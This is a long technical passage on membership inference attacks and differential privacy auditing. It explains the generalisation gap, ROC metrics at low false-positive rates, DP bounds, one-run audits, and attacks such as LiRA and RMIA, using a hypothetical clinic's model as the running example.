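Khalil, Blanco-Justicia and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting*, studied which records are vulnerable to these attacks. They trained a CIFAR-10 network with measures against overfitting until it classified 91.8% of new pictures correctly, and a simple attack still had an advantage of 15.4 points. The pictures the attack identified most reliably were mostly outliers in their class, such as a cat behind a red net. The pixels that drove the model's decision on these pictures often belonged to irrelevant details like the net, whereas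 on typical pictures they belonged to the object itself.

### How well the gap predicts leakage

In 2020, Li and colleagues observed that the best attack they found always had an advantage between one and two times the generalisation gap, on the scale used here. The lower limit follows from the baseline, but the upper limit was only an experimental observation, and later results have exceeded it. Khalil and colleagues measured an advantage of 22.1 points on a CIFAR-10 network with a gap of 12.1. They then trained it with label smoothing, which trains a model to assign slightly less than full probability to each training label. The gap rose only to 13.5 points, but the advantage rose to 37.0, or 2.7 times the gap. They suggest that label smoothing leaves a recognisable pattern in the model's outputs on its training records. Their thresholds were tuned on the target, which slightly overstates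 the attack's advantage, but not by enough to explain the 15-point increase.

Chen and colleagues tested seven types of attack with thresholds set on shadow models alone. The table converts the accuracy of the best attack on each target into advantage:

| Target model | Generalisation gap | Advantage of the best attack | Advantage divided by gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 18-layer network | 37.6 points | 61.1 points | 1.6 |
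| CIFAR-100, 4-layer network | 16.2 points | 26.6 points | 1.6 |
| CIFAR-100, pretrained Swin transformer | 13.6 points | 30.5 points | 2.2 |
| CIFAR-10, 18-layer network | 10.9 points | 22.0 points | 2.0 |
| ImageNet pictures in 100 classes, 28-layer network | 4.5 points | 20.6 points | 4.6 |

Models with larger gaps generally leak more, and Chen and colleagues call the gap a consistent indicator of vulnerability. But the ImageNet model has less than half the gap of the CIFAR-10 model and leaks almost as much. A developer who estimated the ImageNet model's leak from its gap would get a figure more than four times too low.

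The gap works best for comparing versions of the same model. Rahmani and colleagues attacked over 1,000 image networks with the same architecture and training pictures, and counted the members that LiRA caught while wrongly flagging 0.1% of non-members. LiRA's success rose clearly with the gap, though it still differed up to tenfold between models with the same gap. It differed up to a hundredfold between models with the same accuracy on new pictures, which makes that accuracy alone a poor predictor of leakage. Carlini and colleagues had earlier found differences of up to a hundredfold between models with similar gaps. Rahmani's team suspects this is because those models had trained on different pictures, some of which were easier to detect.

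The gap is less useful across different architectures. Preen and Smith (2026), in *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density*, trained 44 networks of varying depth and width on each of two datasets and attacked them all with LiRA. The gap's correlation with the attack's AUC was 0.68 on one dataset and 0.54 on the other. But its correlations with the share of members identified at a false-positive rate of 0.1% were 0.04 and −0.34, respectively, so a larger gap did not mean the attack could confidently identify more members.

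In an early-stopping test by Rahmani and colleagues, overfitting made members slightly easier to guess on average before it exposed particular pictures. Partway through training, one network correctly classified 86.0% of its training pictures and 68.3% of new ones. The simple baseline would have had an advantage equal to that gap, 17.7 points, but LiRA caught only 0.16% of members, barely more than the 0.1% of non-members it wrongly flagged. By the end of training, the gap had grown to 23.2 points and LiRA caught 18.28% of members.

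Tan and colleagues showed, in theory for logistic regression and in experiments for neural networks, that adding parameters can make a model both more accurate on new data and more vulnerable to membership inference. They also found that a larger model can leak less than a smaller one of equal accuracy if the developer regularises it properly, for example by stopping training early. Better test accuracy therefore doesn't show that a new model leaks less than the old one.

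### What a result near 50% means

Suppose an attack on another version of the clinic's model has an accuracy of 50.3%, measured on 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members. Its advantage is 0.6 points with a margin of error of 1.4, so the auditor can conclude that this attack, with this threshold, probably has an advantage of no more than 2 points on records like these. Another attack may do much better, as Song and Mittal found when they re-tested MemGuard and adversarial regularisation.

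The gap baseline is a quick way to catch a failed attack. A model with 99% training accuracy and 81% test accuracy leaks at least 18 points of membership advantage, so an attack that scores 50% on it is broken. In a nearly identical real case, Chen and colleagues adapted a pretrained 50-layer network to CIFAR-100, and it classified 99.99% of its training pictures and 81.46% of new ones correctly. The attack classifier of Shokri and colleagues guessed membership with 50.1% accuracy, although the baseline would score about 59% by the gap formula. An attack that estimates a separate threshold for each record reached 72.6%, with its settings tuned on the target's true membership labels.

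If the gap is small too, the model has passed this check, but the auditor still can't call it safe because a better attack may exist. Differential privacy can limit all attacks because its guarantee comes from how the developer trained the model.

A model can leak seriously even when attack accuracy is correctly measured at close to 50%. Suppose the clinic's model has memorised 100 of its 10,000 members so thoroughly that its confidence in each is higher than in any non-member, and treats the other 9,900 exactly like non-members. The best possible threshold would have an advantage of one point and an accuracy of 50.5%, close to guessing, but an insurer using it could identify all 100 patients with no false positives.

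## ROC curves, low false-positive rates and differential privacy

Accuracy and advantage describe an attack at a single threshold. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve covers every threshold. To draw it, the auditor lowers the threshold from a value that no record passes to one that every record passes. At each step, the auditor plots the false-positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true-positive rate on the vertical axis.

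The curve runs from the bottom left corner, where the attack flags nobody, to the top right, where it flags everybody. Random guessing gives the diagonal between them, because it flags members and non-members equally often. The height of the curve above the diagonal is the membership advantage. The invented thresholds that the clinic's auditor tried on the shadow model give these points:

| Threshold | False-positive rate | True-positive rate | Height above the diagonal |
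|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 26% | 48% | 22 points |
| 0.90 | 50% | 76% | 26 points |
| 0.80 | 62% | 84% | 22 points |

The area under this curve, the AUC, is the chance that a random member scores higher than a random non-member, with a tie counting as half. Joining the clinic's three points and the two corners with straight lines gives an AUC of 0.66. About two thirds of that area lies to the right of the 50% mark, where the attack wrongly flags more than half of the non-members. The region below a false-positive rate of 0.1% can add at most 0.001 to the AUC.

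### The case against averages

An average can hide a serious leak, as the clinic's 100 memorised patients showed. Carlini and colleagues illustrate this with two hypothetical attacks. Attack A is always right about a known 0.1% of users and guesses at random for the rest. Attack B is right about any given user 50.05% of the time. Both have an accuracy of 50.05%, but B is practically useless, while A reveals with certainty whether one user in a thousand was in the training data. A's AUC is also close to the 0.5 of random guessing. If A ranks its chosen members first and everyone else at random, its AUC is 0.5005 (the paper rounds this up to "≈ 51%").

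They also object that accuracy treats a missed member and a false alarm as equally bad. For someone extracting training data, a miss only means recovering fewer records, but a false alarm adds a fake record to the results.

For their test on a real model, they trained a CIFAR-10 network on 25,000 pictures and kept another 25,000 as non-members. The network classified 92% of new pictures correctly. The attack, which declared a picture a member if its loss was low, was 60% accurate overall. But it was right about only 48% of the pictures in the lowest-loss 1%, which it rated most likely to be members. It was right about all of the pictures in the highest-loss 1%, which it rated least likely to be members.

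At every false-positive rate below 20%, the attack did no better than guessing, probably because easy pictures have the lowest losses whether or not they were in the training set. A very high loss is much more informative, because members rarely have one after training. The attack is therefore good at identifying non-members. That is less harmful to the clinic's patients than identifying members, since learning that someone was not in the training set does not reveal a diagnosis.

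### True-positive rate at a low false-positive rate

Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1% or 0.001%, and plotting the whole ROC curve on logarithmic axes. On linear axes, false-positive rates below 0.1% take up a thousandth of the plot's width. Logarithmic axes give the range from 0.01% to 0.1% as much width as the range from 10% to 100%, so an attack that confidently finds a few members becomes visible.

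The clinic's auditor now raises the threshold until only 10 of the 10,000 target non-members pass it, and finds that 300 of the 10,000 target members pass too (invented numbers). The two tests compare like this:

| | Original threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Members flagged | 7,400 | 300 |
| Non-members flagged | 5,000 | 10 |
| Accuracy | 62% | 51.5% |
| Advantage | 24 points | 2.9 points |
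| True-positive rate | 74% | 3% |
| False-positive rate | 50% | 0.1% |

The stricter test scores very poorly on accuracy, but it flags members 30 times as often as non-members, compared with 1.5 times for the original threshold. An insurer would learn much more from a "yes" on the stricter test, though the reliability of that answer would still depend on how rare patients are among the people the insurer screens.

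### How many non-members a low rate needs

The 3% true-positive rate in this result is fairly reliable because it is based on 300 patients, but the 0.1% false-positive rate is based on only ten. The usual way to express this uncertainty is the Clopper–Pearson interval, which is calculated directly from the binomial distribution. Its upper limit is the true rate at which ten or fewer false alarms would have only a 2.5% chance, and its lower limit is the rate at which ten or more would have that chance. For 10 false alarms out of 10,000, the interval runs from about 0.05% to 0.18%, so the attack may flag members anywhere from about 16 to 60 times as often as non-members.

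What matters is the number of false alarms, so lower rates need many more non-members:

| False-positive rate | Non-members for about 10 false alarms | Non-members for about 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 0.01% | 100,000 | 1 million |
| 0.001% | 1 million | 10 million |

With 10 false alarms, the true false-positive rate could be anywhere from about half to nearly twice the measured rate. With 100, it is probably within about a fifth of the measured rate. An audit with no false alarms among 10,000 non-members would show only that the rate is below 0.03%, with 95% confidence.

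Few datasets are large enough for the lower rows, so researchers often train many target models and pool the scores. Jälkö and colleagues point out that a pooled false-positive rate is an average over records. A pooled rate of 0.1% could mean that the attack wrongly flags 1% of the clinic's patients in one model out of ten each and never wrongly flags anyone else. They rescale each record's scores by the mean and spread of its scores under models that did not train on it, which gives every record about the same false-positive rate. In their tests, pooling without this step overstated the average true-positive rate.

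### Different uses, different metrics

The true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate is now a widespread standard, but it suits an attacker who needs to be sure. Someone checking whether a company trained on copyrighted texts will examine every flagged text anyway, so for them a missed text is worse than a false alarm. Chen and colleagues therefore report balanced accuracy, for cases where both errors are about equally bad, and two stricter measures. The first is the true-positive rate when the attack wrongly flags 0.1% of non-members. The second is the true-negative rate, the share of non-members the attack correctly rules out, when it misses 0.1% of members.

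On an 18-layer network trained on CIFAR-100, which attack looks best depends on the metric. The quantile attack in the table predicts a separate threshold for each record. RMIA compares a record's score with the scores of other records and models.

| Attack | Accuracy | Members found at 0.1% FPR | Non-members ruled out when missing 0.1% of members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off on confidence | 81.9% | 8.7% | 60.7% |
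| Quantile attack | 80.5% | 0.2% | 47.4% |
| RMIA | 75.3% | 9.4% | 47.9% |

The quantile attack is five points more accurate than RMIA but confidently identifies almost no members. Chen and colleagues recommend RMIA when false alarms are a serious problem, but their results for it are mixed. On their ImageNet model, a plain confidence cut-off found 6.2% of members at the same false-positive rate, and RMIA found 0.7%. The confidence cut-off was also much better at identifying non-members than members, as was the loss attack on CIFAR-10.

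These figures come from audit mode, and so does the clinic's 3%, because the auditor set the stricter threshold using the target's own non-members. Switching to attack mode, which sets thresholds on shadow models, lowers accuracy by an amount that varies a good deal. For the confidence cut-off, the drop was 1.6 points on the CIFAR-100 network and 6.9 on the ImageNet model.

For measuring how exposed a single record is, Jälkö and colleagues consider AUC a practical substitute for the true-positive rate at a 0.1% false-positive rate, which would take an enormous number of models to estimate for one record. They acknowledge that AUC can miss leaks that happen rarely.

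### How differential privacy limits the curve

Every result so far depends on the attack, whereas differential privacy limits all attacks at once. To see how, take two training sets that are identical except that one contains a particular patient and the other has somebody else in that place. The algorithm is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible models,

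P(model falls in S, trained with the patient) ≤ e^ε × P(model falls in S, trained without the patient) + δ,

and the same holds with the two training sets exchanged. The probabilities come from the random choices in training, such as the noise that DP-SGD adds. A small ε (epsilon) means that the patient's presence hardly changes which model comes out. The δ (delta) allows for rare exceptions and is usually tiny, for example 0.00001.

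Now let S be all the models on which an attack would call this patient a member. The left side is then the attack's true-positive rate for the patient, and the probability on the right is its false-positive rate. So

TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ.

The differential privacy bound on the true-positive rate holds for any attack, including one by someone who knows every other training record. It also holds for rates averaged over many patients if the auditor split them at random into members and non-members. With ε = 1 and a negligible δ, an attack with a false-positive rate of 0.1% can find at most 0.27% of members.

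Letting S be the models on which the attack answers "non-member", and exchanging the training sets, gives a matching limit:

1 − FPR ≤ e^ε × (1 − TPR) + δ.

This inequality matters at high false-positive rates. At a false-positive rate of 50% and ε = 1, the earlier inequality allows a true-positive rate of up to 136%, which rules out nothing, while this one allows at most 82%. *Bayesian Estimation of Differential Privacy* (Zanella-Béguelin, Wutschitz and colleagues, 2022) uses a theorem that an algorithm is (ε, δ)-differentially private if and only if every attack on every such pair of training sets obeys both inequalities.

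Adding the two inequalities gives a limit on advantage. Writing A for TPR − FPR, the sum is

1 + A ≤ e^ε × (1 − A) + 2δ,

and solving for A gives

A ≤ (e^ε − 1 + 2δ) / (e^ε + 1).

At ε = 1, this limits the attack's advantage (TPR − FPR) to 46 percentage points and its accuracy to 73%. Yeom and colleagues had proved a limit of e^ε − 1, which is 172 points at ε = 1. Since no advantage can exceed 100 points, their limit is uninformative when ε is above 0.69. It is loose because it uses only one inequality. With δ = 0, that inequality is TPR − FPR ≤ (e^ε − 1) × FPR, and their limit corresponds to FPR = 1. *That which we call private* (2019) rearranges the same inequality to get a limit of 1 − e^(−ε), or 63 points at ε = 1.

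The table shows what differential privacy permits at other values of ε, with δ close to zero:

| ε | Highest TPR at 0.1% FPR | Highest advantage | Highest accuracy | Yeom and colleagues' limit on advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.16% | 24 points | 62% | 65 points |
| 1 | 0.27% | 46 points | 73% | None |
| 2 | 0.74% | 76 points | 88% | None |
| 4 | 5.5% | 96 points | 98% | None |

Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues describe an ε of about 4 as a common choice, but it rules out little, as the last row shows. Training with such values still often defeats real attacks, because the guarantee has to hold even against attackers far more powerful than most. *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large Epsilon Defend Against Practical Membership Inference* (2024) gives an extreme example, an algorithm that has no finite ε, although an attacker who doesn't know the other members can guess membership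 correctly at most two thirds of the time.

### From an attack back to epsilon

An auditor can also run the argument backwards. If an attack does better than a given ε allows, the algorithm's true ε must be larger. Rearranging the limit on the true-positive rate gives

ε ≥ ln[(TPR − δ) / FPR].

The clinic's stricter test has a true-positive rate of 3% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, so ε would have to be at least ln 30, or 3.4. The original threshold is much more accurate, but it implies only ε ≥ 0.65, using the other inequality.

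The bound of 3.4 ignores sampling error. A careful auditor would use the low end of the interval for the true-positive rate, 2.7%, and the high end for the false-positive rate, 0.18%, which lowers the bound to about 2.7. Sample size also limits how large an ε an audit can establish. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues calculate that even an attack that is right in every one of 2,000 trials shows only that ε is at least about 6, with 90% confidence.

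Trying many thresholds and reporting the highest lower bound on ε invalidates the bound's confidence level, because the highest value is partly due to chance. *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias* (Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues, 2026) found this mistake in several published audits. Without a correction, the audits' lower bounds exceeded the proven upper limit up to four times as often as their confidence level allowed. Valid methods gave lower bounds 5% to 93% smaller.

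The auditor can avoid the problem by fixing the threshold, or the number of false alarms, in advance. The auditor can also choose the threshold on half of the scores and compute the bound on the other half, or divide the permitted error among all the thresholds on a list made in advance. With ten thresholds, the clinic's bound would fall from 2.7 to about 2.4. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality covers every possible threshold at once, but its margin of error is the same at every threshold. With 10,000 non-members, that margin is 1.4 percentage points, which is far larger than a false-positive rate of 0.1% and would reduce the clinic's bound to 0.1.

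### Why one training run is not enough

Even the corrected figure wrongly treats the clinic's 20,000 guesses as independent. They all come from one model, so if that training run happened to memorise unusually much, many guesses would be right together. Differential privacy compares the models the clinic would get by training many times with one patient's data and many times without it, but the clinic's audit counts how many patients the attack flags in a single model.

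The classic approach is to train hundreds of models, half with a chosen record and half without it, and attack each one. In a strict audit, each sample is a newly trained model. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues simulated an attack with 60% accuracy to find how many samples are needed to estimate ε to within ±0.15. Clopper–Pearson intervals needed about 1,500 samples. The researchers' own method, which estimates the two error rates jointly, needed just over 500.

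Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, proved that a single run can give a valid bound if the auditor controls who gets into the training set:

1. Choose the records to test, and flip a separate fair coin for each to decide whether to include it.
2. Train the model once.
3. Score the records. Guess "member" for a fixed number with the highest scores and "non-member" for a fixed number with the lowest, and make no guess about the rest.
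4. Count the correct guesses.

If the algorithm is differentially private with a negligible δ, the auditor can do no better than someone whose guesses are each independently correct with probability e^ε / (e^ε + 1). The proof requires independent coin flips but not independent scores, so the scores can come from the same model.

Suppose the clinic had flipped a coin to decide whether to include each of the 20,000 patients in the training data, and the auditor had decided in advance to guess "member" for the 310 highest scores. With 300 correct guesses, the lower bound on ε would be about 2.9 at 95% confidence. If the clinic had claimed ε = 2, this would be strong evidence of an error in its proof or its code.

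A low bound, on the other hand, would not confirm the claim. Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett (2025), in *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?*, show this with three toy algorithms, none of which has a finite ε:

- One publishes a single randomly chosen record. It betrays that person completely, but the auditor has to guess about many others and learns nothing about them.
- Another publishes the whole dataset with a small probability and otherwise publishes nothing. A single run will probably miss the disaster.
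- The last takes a list of zeros and ones and reports only whether the number of ones is odd. Someone who knows every entry but one can work out the missing entry, but a one-run auditor is unsure about all of them at once.

In each case, the best possible one-run audit does little better than random guessing. Keinan and colleagues call the last problem interference, and find that it is still a large obstacle for DP-SGD, which adds up the effects of many records at every step. When Steinke and colleagues audited a CIFAR-10 network with a proven ε of 4, inspecting the parameters throughout training, they obtained a lower bound of 1.8, so the true ε could lie anywhere between 1.8 and 4.

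Later work has narrowed such gaps. *Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference* (2025) used a stronger attack to raise the bound up to threefold in some settings. *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) uses the whole distribution of scores instead of turning them into yes-or-no guesses. *Tight Privacy Audit in One Run* (2025) reports bounds that match the true ε for several common algorithms, including cases where δ is not zero. According to Keinan and colleagues' results, no one-run method of this kind can match the true ε for every algorithm.

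Many of these audits plant artificial records, called canaries, that are easy to detect. Jälkö and colleagues caution that real records may be more or less exposed than the canaries, so the resulting bound applies to the training algorithm and not to the clinic's patients.

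## Testing each record with many shadow models

So far, the clinic's auditor has used one threshold for all patients, or one per outcome. This works poorly because some patients are much easier to predict than others. The model may give a 97% probability that a healthy young patient will stay out of hospital, even if that patient's record was not in the training set. For a patient with a rare combination of conditions, it may give the correct outcome a probability of only 80%, even after training on that patient's record. With a threshold of 90%, the auditor would wrongly label the first patient a member of the training set and the second a non-member.

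Carlini and colleagues showed that the same loss can be strong evidence of membership for one picture and no evidence for another. They trained 1,024 models on random subsets of CIFAR-10 and, for individual pictures, compared the losses of models that had trained on the picture with the losses of models that had not. Some pictures have a low loss either way, so a low loss is weak evidence of membership. Others stay hard to fit even after training. Some outliers have a high loss when left out and a very low one when included, so a very low loss is strong evidence that the model trained on them.

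### The Likelihood Ratio Attack

LiRA, the Likelihood Ratio Attack of Carlini and colleagues, works out for each record what the target's output would probably look like with and without that record in the training set. Suppose the clinic trains the target on a random 20,000 of its 40,000 records. The auditor then does the following:

1. Choose 256 random halves of the 40,000 records so that every record is in exactly 128 of them, and train a shadow model on each half. For any one patient, this gives 128 IN models, which trained on the patient's record, and 128 OUT models, which did not.
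2. Run the patient's record through all 256 models and note each model's confidence p in the true outcome.
3. Convert each confidence to the logit scale, φ = ln(p / (1 − p)).
4. Calculate the mean and standard deviation of the 128 IN values, and do the same for the 128 OUT values. Each pair of numbers defines a Gaussian, or bell curve.
5. Query the target model on the record and convert its confidence in the same way.
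6. Divide the height of the IN curve at that value by the height of the OUT curve.

The result is the likelihood ratio,

Λ = N(φ; μ_in, σ_in²) / N(φ; μ_out, σ_out²),

where N is the height of the Gaussian with the given mean and variance. A ratio above 1 favours membership. The auditor uses it as the attack score and sets a threshold on it. The same 256 models serve for all 40,000 patients, because each patient is in half of them.

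These invented figures are for the two patients from the opening example:

| | Typical patient | Unusual patient |
|---|---|---|
| OUT models: mean and standard deviation of φ | 3.9 and 0.6 | −0.8 and 0.9 |
| IN models: mean and standard deviation of φ | 4.3 and 0.6 | 1.6 and 0.7 |
| Target's confidence | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| Target's φ | 3.48 | 1.39 |
| Height of the IN curve | 0.259 | 0.544 |
| Height of the OUT curve | 0.518 | 0.023 |
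| Likelihood ratio | 0.5 | 23 |

On the ordinary scale, the OUT models' confidence in the typical patient's outcome is about 98% and the IN models' is about 99%, so the target's 97% is slightly more typical of a model trained without the record. For the unusual patient, confidence is typically about 31% without the record and 83% with it. The target's 80% is 23 times as likely under the IN curve as under the OUT curve. If the probability that this patient is a member was 50% beforehand, it is now 23/24, or 96%.

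The method relies on the Neyman–Pearson lemma: at a given false-positive rate, no test has a higher true-positive rate than a threshold on the likelihood ratio. Ideally, this ratio would compare how probable the entire trained model is with and without the record. Nobody can calculate that, so LiRA uses a single output of the model instead. The lemma's guarantee then applies only to tests that use this one number, and only if the two bell curves are accurate.

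Converting each confidence p to its logit, log(p/(1 − p)), makes the Gaussian fits accurate. Confidence cannot exceed 1, so the values for easy records bunch up near that limit and do not follow a bell curve. The logit scale spreads them out, turning 0.99 into 4.6 and 0.999 into 6.9. Carlini and colleagues found that a Gaussian fits the logit well but fits confidence and loss badly. They also recommend computing 1 − p by adding up the probabilities of the wrong classes, because subtracting p from 1 is numerically unstable when p is very close to 1.

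Fitting curves also reduces the number of shadow models needed. With 128 OUT models, an auditor who counted how many were at least as confident as the target could not measure a false-positive rate below 1 in 128. A fitted curve can estimate lower rates, though its far tail is an extrapolation.

If the developer used data augmentation, the attacker can also query the model on altered copies of the record. On CIFAR-10, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA identified 5.6% of members with one query per picture, 7.5% when it added the mirror image, and 8.4% with 18 versions of each picture. Using 162 versions gave no further improvement. The clinic's records have no such copies, so its auditor would be limited to one query per record.

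### Training only OUT models

The procedure above, known as online LiRA, needs shadow models trained on the record being tested. An auditor who has all the records from the start can train these models in advance, but an insurer that received a new name to test every week would have to train new models every week.

Offline LiRA avoids this by using only OUT models, which the attacker can train in advance. It measures how unusual the target's confidence would be if the record were not a member:

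Λ_off = Φ((φ − μ_out) / σ_out),

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. The unusual patient's φ is 2.43 standard deviations above the OUT mean, so the score is 0.992. Fewer than 1% of models that had never seen this record would be so confident about it. The typical patient scores 0.24.

Offline LiRA does not use the IN curve, so it can't test whether a surprisingly high confidence is also what membership would produce. Carlini and colleagues found that this caused only a small loss. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, offline LiRA caught at most 20% fewer members than online LiRA with the same number of shadow models. *ImpMIA* (Golbari, Wasserman and colleagues, 2026) later reported a much larger loss in an attack on an 18-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, using 256 shadow models. At a false-positive rate of 0.01%, online LiRA caught 5.28% of members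 and offline LiRA caught 1.94%. The two tests used different networks, training recipes and false-positive rates, and it is unclear which of these differences mattered. An auditor with the full list of records has little reason to use the offline version.

### The 2022 comparison

In 2022, Carlini and colleagues compared LiRA with eight older attacks on the same models, using 256 shadow models for each attack that used them. The table shows six of the attacks. Two of the older attacks, which earlier sections did not cover, also judged each record separately. Sablayrolles and colleagues, in 2019, compared a record's loss with the midpoint between its average loss under IN models and under OUT models. Long and colleagues attacked only the 10% of records that looked least like any other, and made no confident guesses about the rest.

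| Attack | Threshold varies by | CIFAR-10: TPR at 0.1% FPR | CIFAR-10: accuracy | CIFAR-100: TPR at 0.1% FPR | CIFAR-100: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yeom and colleagues | Nothing | 0.0% | 59.4% | 0.0% | 78.0% |
| Shokri and colleagues | Class | 0.3% | 59.6% | 1.6% | 74.5% |
| Song and Mittal | Class | 0.1% | 59.5% | 1.4% | 77.3% |
| Sablayrolles and colleagues | Record | 1.7% | 56.3% | 7.4% | 69.1% |
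| Long and colleagues | Record | 2.2% | 53.5% | 4.7% | 54.5% |
| LiRA | Record | 8.4% | 63.8% | 27.6% | 82.6% |

On CIFAR-10, LiRA is about four points more accurate than the attack classifier of Shokri and colleagues, and it identifies 28 times as many members when few false alarms are allowed. The attack by Long and colleagues is the least accurate in the table, but under the same limit on false alarms it identifies more members than every attack that uses one threshold per class or none, because it concentrates its guesses on the records most likely to stand out.

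On language data, LiRA performed only slightly better than Sablayrolles and colleagues' attack. For a small text model, LiRA found 1.4% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, compared with 1.0% for the other attack, and both were about 66% accurate. All these figures use thresholds tuned on the target model.

To see where the gain comes from, Carlini and colleagues started from a plain loss threshold and added the parts of LiRA one at a time. On CIFAR-10, the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 0.1% rose as follows:

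| Attack | TPR |
|---|---|
| One threshold on the loss | 0.0% |
| A threshold for each record, from IN and OUT models | 1.7% |
| The same, on the logit scale | 1.9% |
| The same, with fitted Gaussians | 5.6% |
| The same, with several queries per picture | 8.4% |

Sablayrolles and colleagues compare only averages, so a confidence far from a record's mean looks equally suspicious whether that record's confidence varies widely between models or stays stable. Including the standard deviations corrects for this.

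The full attack takes about a day of computing on CIFAR-10, where one model took six minutes to train. Adding shadow models beyond 64 brought smaller and smaller gains. Below 64, the attack quickly got worse because a standard deviation calculated from a few values is unreliable. Sharing one IN and one OUT standard deviation among all records, while still estimating the means for each record separately, addresses this problem. With 1,024 models, this shortcut lowered the true-positive rate only from 8.4% to 7.9%.

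### What the threshold depends on

LiRA is one of several attacks that tailor the threshold. Ye and colleagues sorted such attacks by what the threshold depends on. In each case the attacker collects losses from situations in which the record was not a member, and sets the threshold so that a chosen share of them, the tolerated false-positive rate, falls below it. The attacks differ in which situations they collect:

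- Attack S uses other people's records on shadow models, sorted by class. This is the method of Shokri and colleagues in a simpler form.
- Attack P uses other people's records on the target model itself, so it needs no shadow models.
- Attack R uses the record under test on many models that did not train on it. Offline LiRA does the same but fits a Gaussian.
- Attack D uses the record under test on models that imitate this particular target. The attacker takes fresh records from the population, labels them with the target's own output probabilities, and trains new models on them. The procedure is called distillation. The new models should pick up most of what the target learned, apart from its memory of the record under test.
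- Attack L uses the record under test on models trained on the target's exact training set without that record. The attacker would have to know every other member, so this one is an ideal for comparison.

Ye and colleagues tried all five on a model of shoppers' purchase histories and counted how many of 500 members each attack flagged:

| Attack | Threshold depends on | Members found at about 5% FPR | Members found at about 30% FPR |
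|---|---|---|---|
| S | Class | 6.6% | 57.6% |
| P | Target model | 6.6% | 59.2% |
| R | Record | 20.4% | 73.0% |
| D | Record and target model | 18.0% | 78.0% |
| L | Record and the rest of the training set | 81.6% | 96.8% |

Tailoring the threshold to the record tripled the number of members found at the lower false-positive rate. Tailoring it to the target model alone hardly helped, and Attacks S and P mostly flagged the same people. Attack D did slightly worse than R at the lower rate, which Ye and colleagues attribute to distilled models being imperfect copies. Attack L found far more members than the others, so attackers who did not know the rest of the training set missed much of what the model revealed. Even a strong result from Attack R or LiRA may therefore be far below the worst case.

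Out of 5,000 training records, Attack R reliably caught about 450 that the simple attacks, S and P, reliably missed, while S and P reliably caught about 125 that R reliably missed. When Ye and colleagues ran Attack L on each group, the 450 were the most exposed. They tended to have a higher loss than the records the simple attacks caught, so a threshold on loss alone misses them.

### Which attack for which budget

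An auditor who can train only a few shadow models cannot fit good curves for each record. *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks* (Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri, 2024) presents the robust membership inference attack (RMIA), which is designed for this case. RMIA divides the target model's confidence in the patient's true outcome by the shadow models' average confidence in it. It does the same for many random people from the population. The patient's score is the share of those people whose ratio is smaller than the patient's by at least a set factor.

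For the unusual patient, the target's 0.80 divided by an average of 0.57 gives a ratio of 1.4. If 97% of random people have a ratio sufficiently below that, the score is 0.97. The attacker uses the population records to learn what ratio is ordinary on this target, which partly makes up for having few shadow models. Zarifzadeh and colleagues report that RMIA works well with a single shadow model, when earlier attacks are close to guessing, and that it also beats them when there are many shadow models.

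Independent tests only partly agree. Golbari and colleagues ran the published RMIA code on three sets of pictures, with 256 shadow models that matched the target's training. The table gives the share of members found at a false-positive rate of 0.01%, averaged over five targets:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CINIC-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online LiRA | 5.28% | 24.26% | 7.59% |
| Offline LiRA | 1.94% | 5.88% | 2.59% |
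| Online RMIA | 1.48% | 14.69% | 0.24% |
| Offline RMIA | 3.47% | 25.98% | 0.24% |
| Attack R | 2.56% | 19.04% | 4.62% |
| Attack P | 0.01% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

With a budget of this size, online LiRA is the safest choice. It had clearly the best results on two of the datasets and came within two points of offline RMIA on the third. Small differences between attacks mean little here, because a false-positive rate of 0.01% on 25,000 non-members allows only two false alarms. Golbari and colleagues say their RMIA figures fall short of the original ones because RMIA's results at very low false-positive rates are sensitive to small differences in how the models were trained.

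RMIA is the natural attack to use with one or a few shadow models, but its mixed results in Chen and colleagues' benchmark, which used five, are a reason not to rely on it alone. Running a second attack on the existing shadow models takes almost no extra compute. As with thresholds, the auditor should decide beforehand which attack's result to report as the main one.

An auditor who has the model's parameters but can't reproduce its training can use ImpMIA, an attack by Golbari and colleagues that needs no shadow models. It builds on a theoretical result that a trained network's parameters are approximately a weighted sum of contributions from its training records. The attacker computes the contribution that each candidate record would make, then searches for the weights that best rebuild the actual parameters. Records that were in the training set should get large weights.

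When Golbari and colleagues gave the shadow models the wrong training settings and mixed unrelated pictures into the candidates, online LiRA's CIFAR-10 result fell from 5.28% to 0.55%, while ImpMIA reached 2.76%. ImpMIA took 12 to 16 hours on one graphics processor, compared with about 48 for 256 shadow models. But it works best when the candidate list contains most of the training set, and it did about as well as LiRA when the list held only a tenth of it. The clinic's auditor has the training code, and with matching shadow models LiRA did better than ImpMIA on all three datasets.

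### How unequal the risk is

With a score for each record, the auditor can also see whose data is exposed. To measure this exposure for each of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures, Aerni and colleagues trained 20,000 models on random halves of the set and attacked them with LiRA, using 64 shadow models. They set a separate threshold for each picture so that the attack flagged it in at most 0.1% of the models not trained on it. They then counted how often the attack flagged the picture in the models trained on it.

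The true-positive rate was 99.9% for the most exposed picture and 63% for the 500 most exposed pictures together, compared with 4% in the usual calculation over all pictures at once. Many of the most exposed pictures were mislabelled, such as people labelled "truck". Others were ambiguous, like a bird on a car, or unusual examples of their class, like a boat on land.

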